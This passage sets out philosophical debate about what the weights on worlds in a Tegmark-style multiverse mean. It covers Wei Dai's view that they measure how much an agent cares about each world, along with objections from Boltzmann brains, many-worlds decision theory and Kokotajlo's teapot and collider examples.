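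But it is hard to say what it means for one world to exist more than another, beyond having a larger weight. Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which worlds are more real, and that before observing anything we would have no information about how reality is distributed among them. The weights may not explain our orderly experience either. In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Nevin Climenhaga argues that on Tegmark's view most observers would be "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance and don't have the histories they seem to remember. Giving simple universes more weight doesn't by itself solve this, because a universe with simple laws might contain many such brains.

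Dai considers two other readings of the weights. On the first, only one world is real and the weights are our beliefs about which one, but this requires giving up the supposition that every computation happens. On the second, all the worlds are real and the weights are an agent's beliefs about which one she is in. Dai replies that before the agent has observed anything, she has no reason to think one world more likely than another. The second reading also brings back the question of which instance the agent is.

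Dai leans towards a different view, on which all the worlds are equally real and a weight is how much the agent *cares* about what happens in each. Since the agent multiplies weights by utilities, we can't tell from her choices whether a universe has a small weight or whether she cares little about it. The weights are still arbitrary, but people may be entitled to arbitrary values in a way they aren't to arbitrary beliefs. Dai admits that this may only add another hard problem about values to the ones we already have.

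Philosophers have debated a similar idea about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Hilary Greaves proposed that a rational agent should care about each branch in proportion to its quantum weight. Price replies in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) that even an agent who cares about the people in every branch needn't maximize a weighted sum of their welfare. She might instead want the worst branch to be as good as possible. In the example with weights of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹²⁰, she might then refuse the option because of the loss of 1,000 in one universe, however little weight that universe had.

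A commenter on Dai's post asks why, if the weights are up to us, we shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out as we wish. Dai answers that we don't in fact care that way and can't change our values just because it would be convenient. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds were real probably wouldn't start spending all her money on lottery tickets. This suggests she already cares more about simple worlds, or at least acts as if she does.

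Daniel Kokotajlo raises a stronger objection in the comments on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014). Suppose someone believes there is a teapot in orbit between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, some of his copies do live near such a teapot, so he could defend acting on his belief by saying that those copies matter most to him. Almost any theory could be saved this way, so the caring view gains no support from the fact that it recommends ordinary behavior. Scott Garrabrant, who defends the view, accepts that there is no objective difference between the teapot believer's weights and his own. He weights worlds by description length because that seems to him the closest he can come to treating them all equally. Dai more cautiously suggests that this weighting may look reasonable only because a finite brain can't distribute its concern very differently.

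Kokotajlo also imagines a society split into two sides that measure simplicity differently and so disagree about what a huge particle collider will show. If the weights are beliefs about the world, the experiment can count against one side. But if they only reflect how much each side cares about different worlds, the losing side can say that it never made a prediction and just turned out to live in a world it cared less about.
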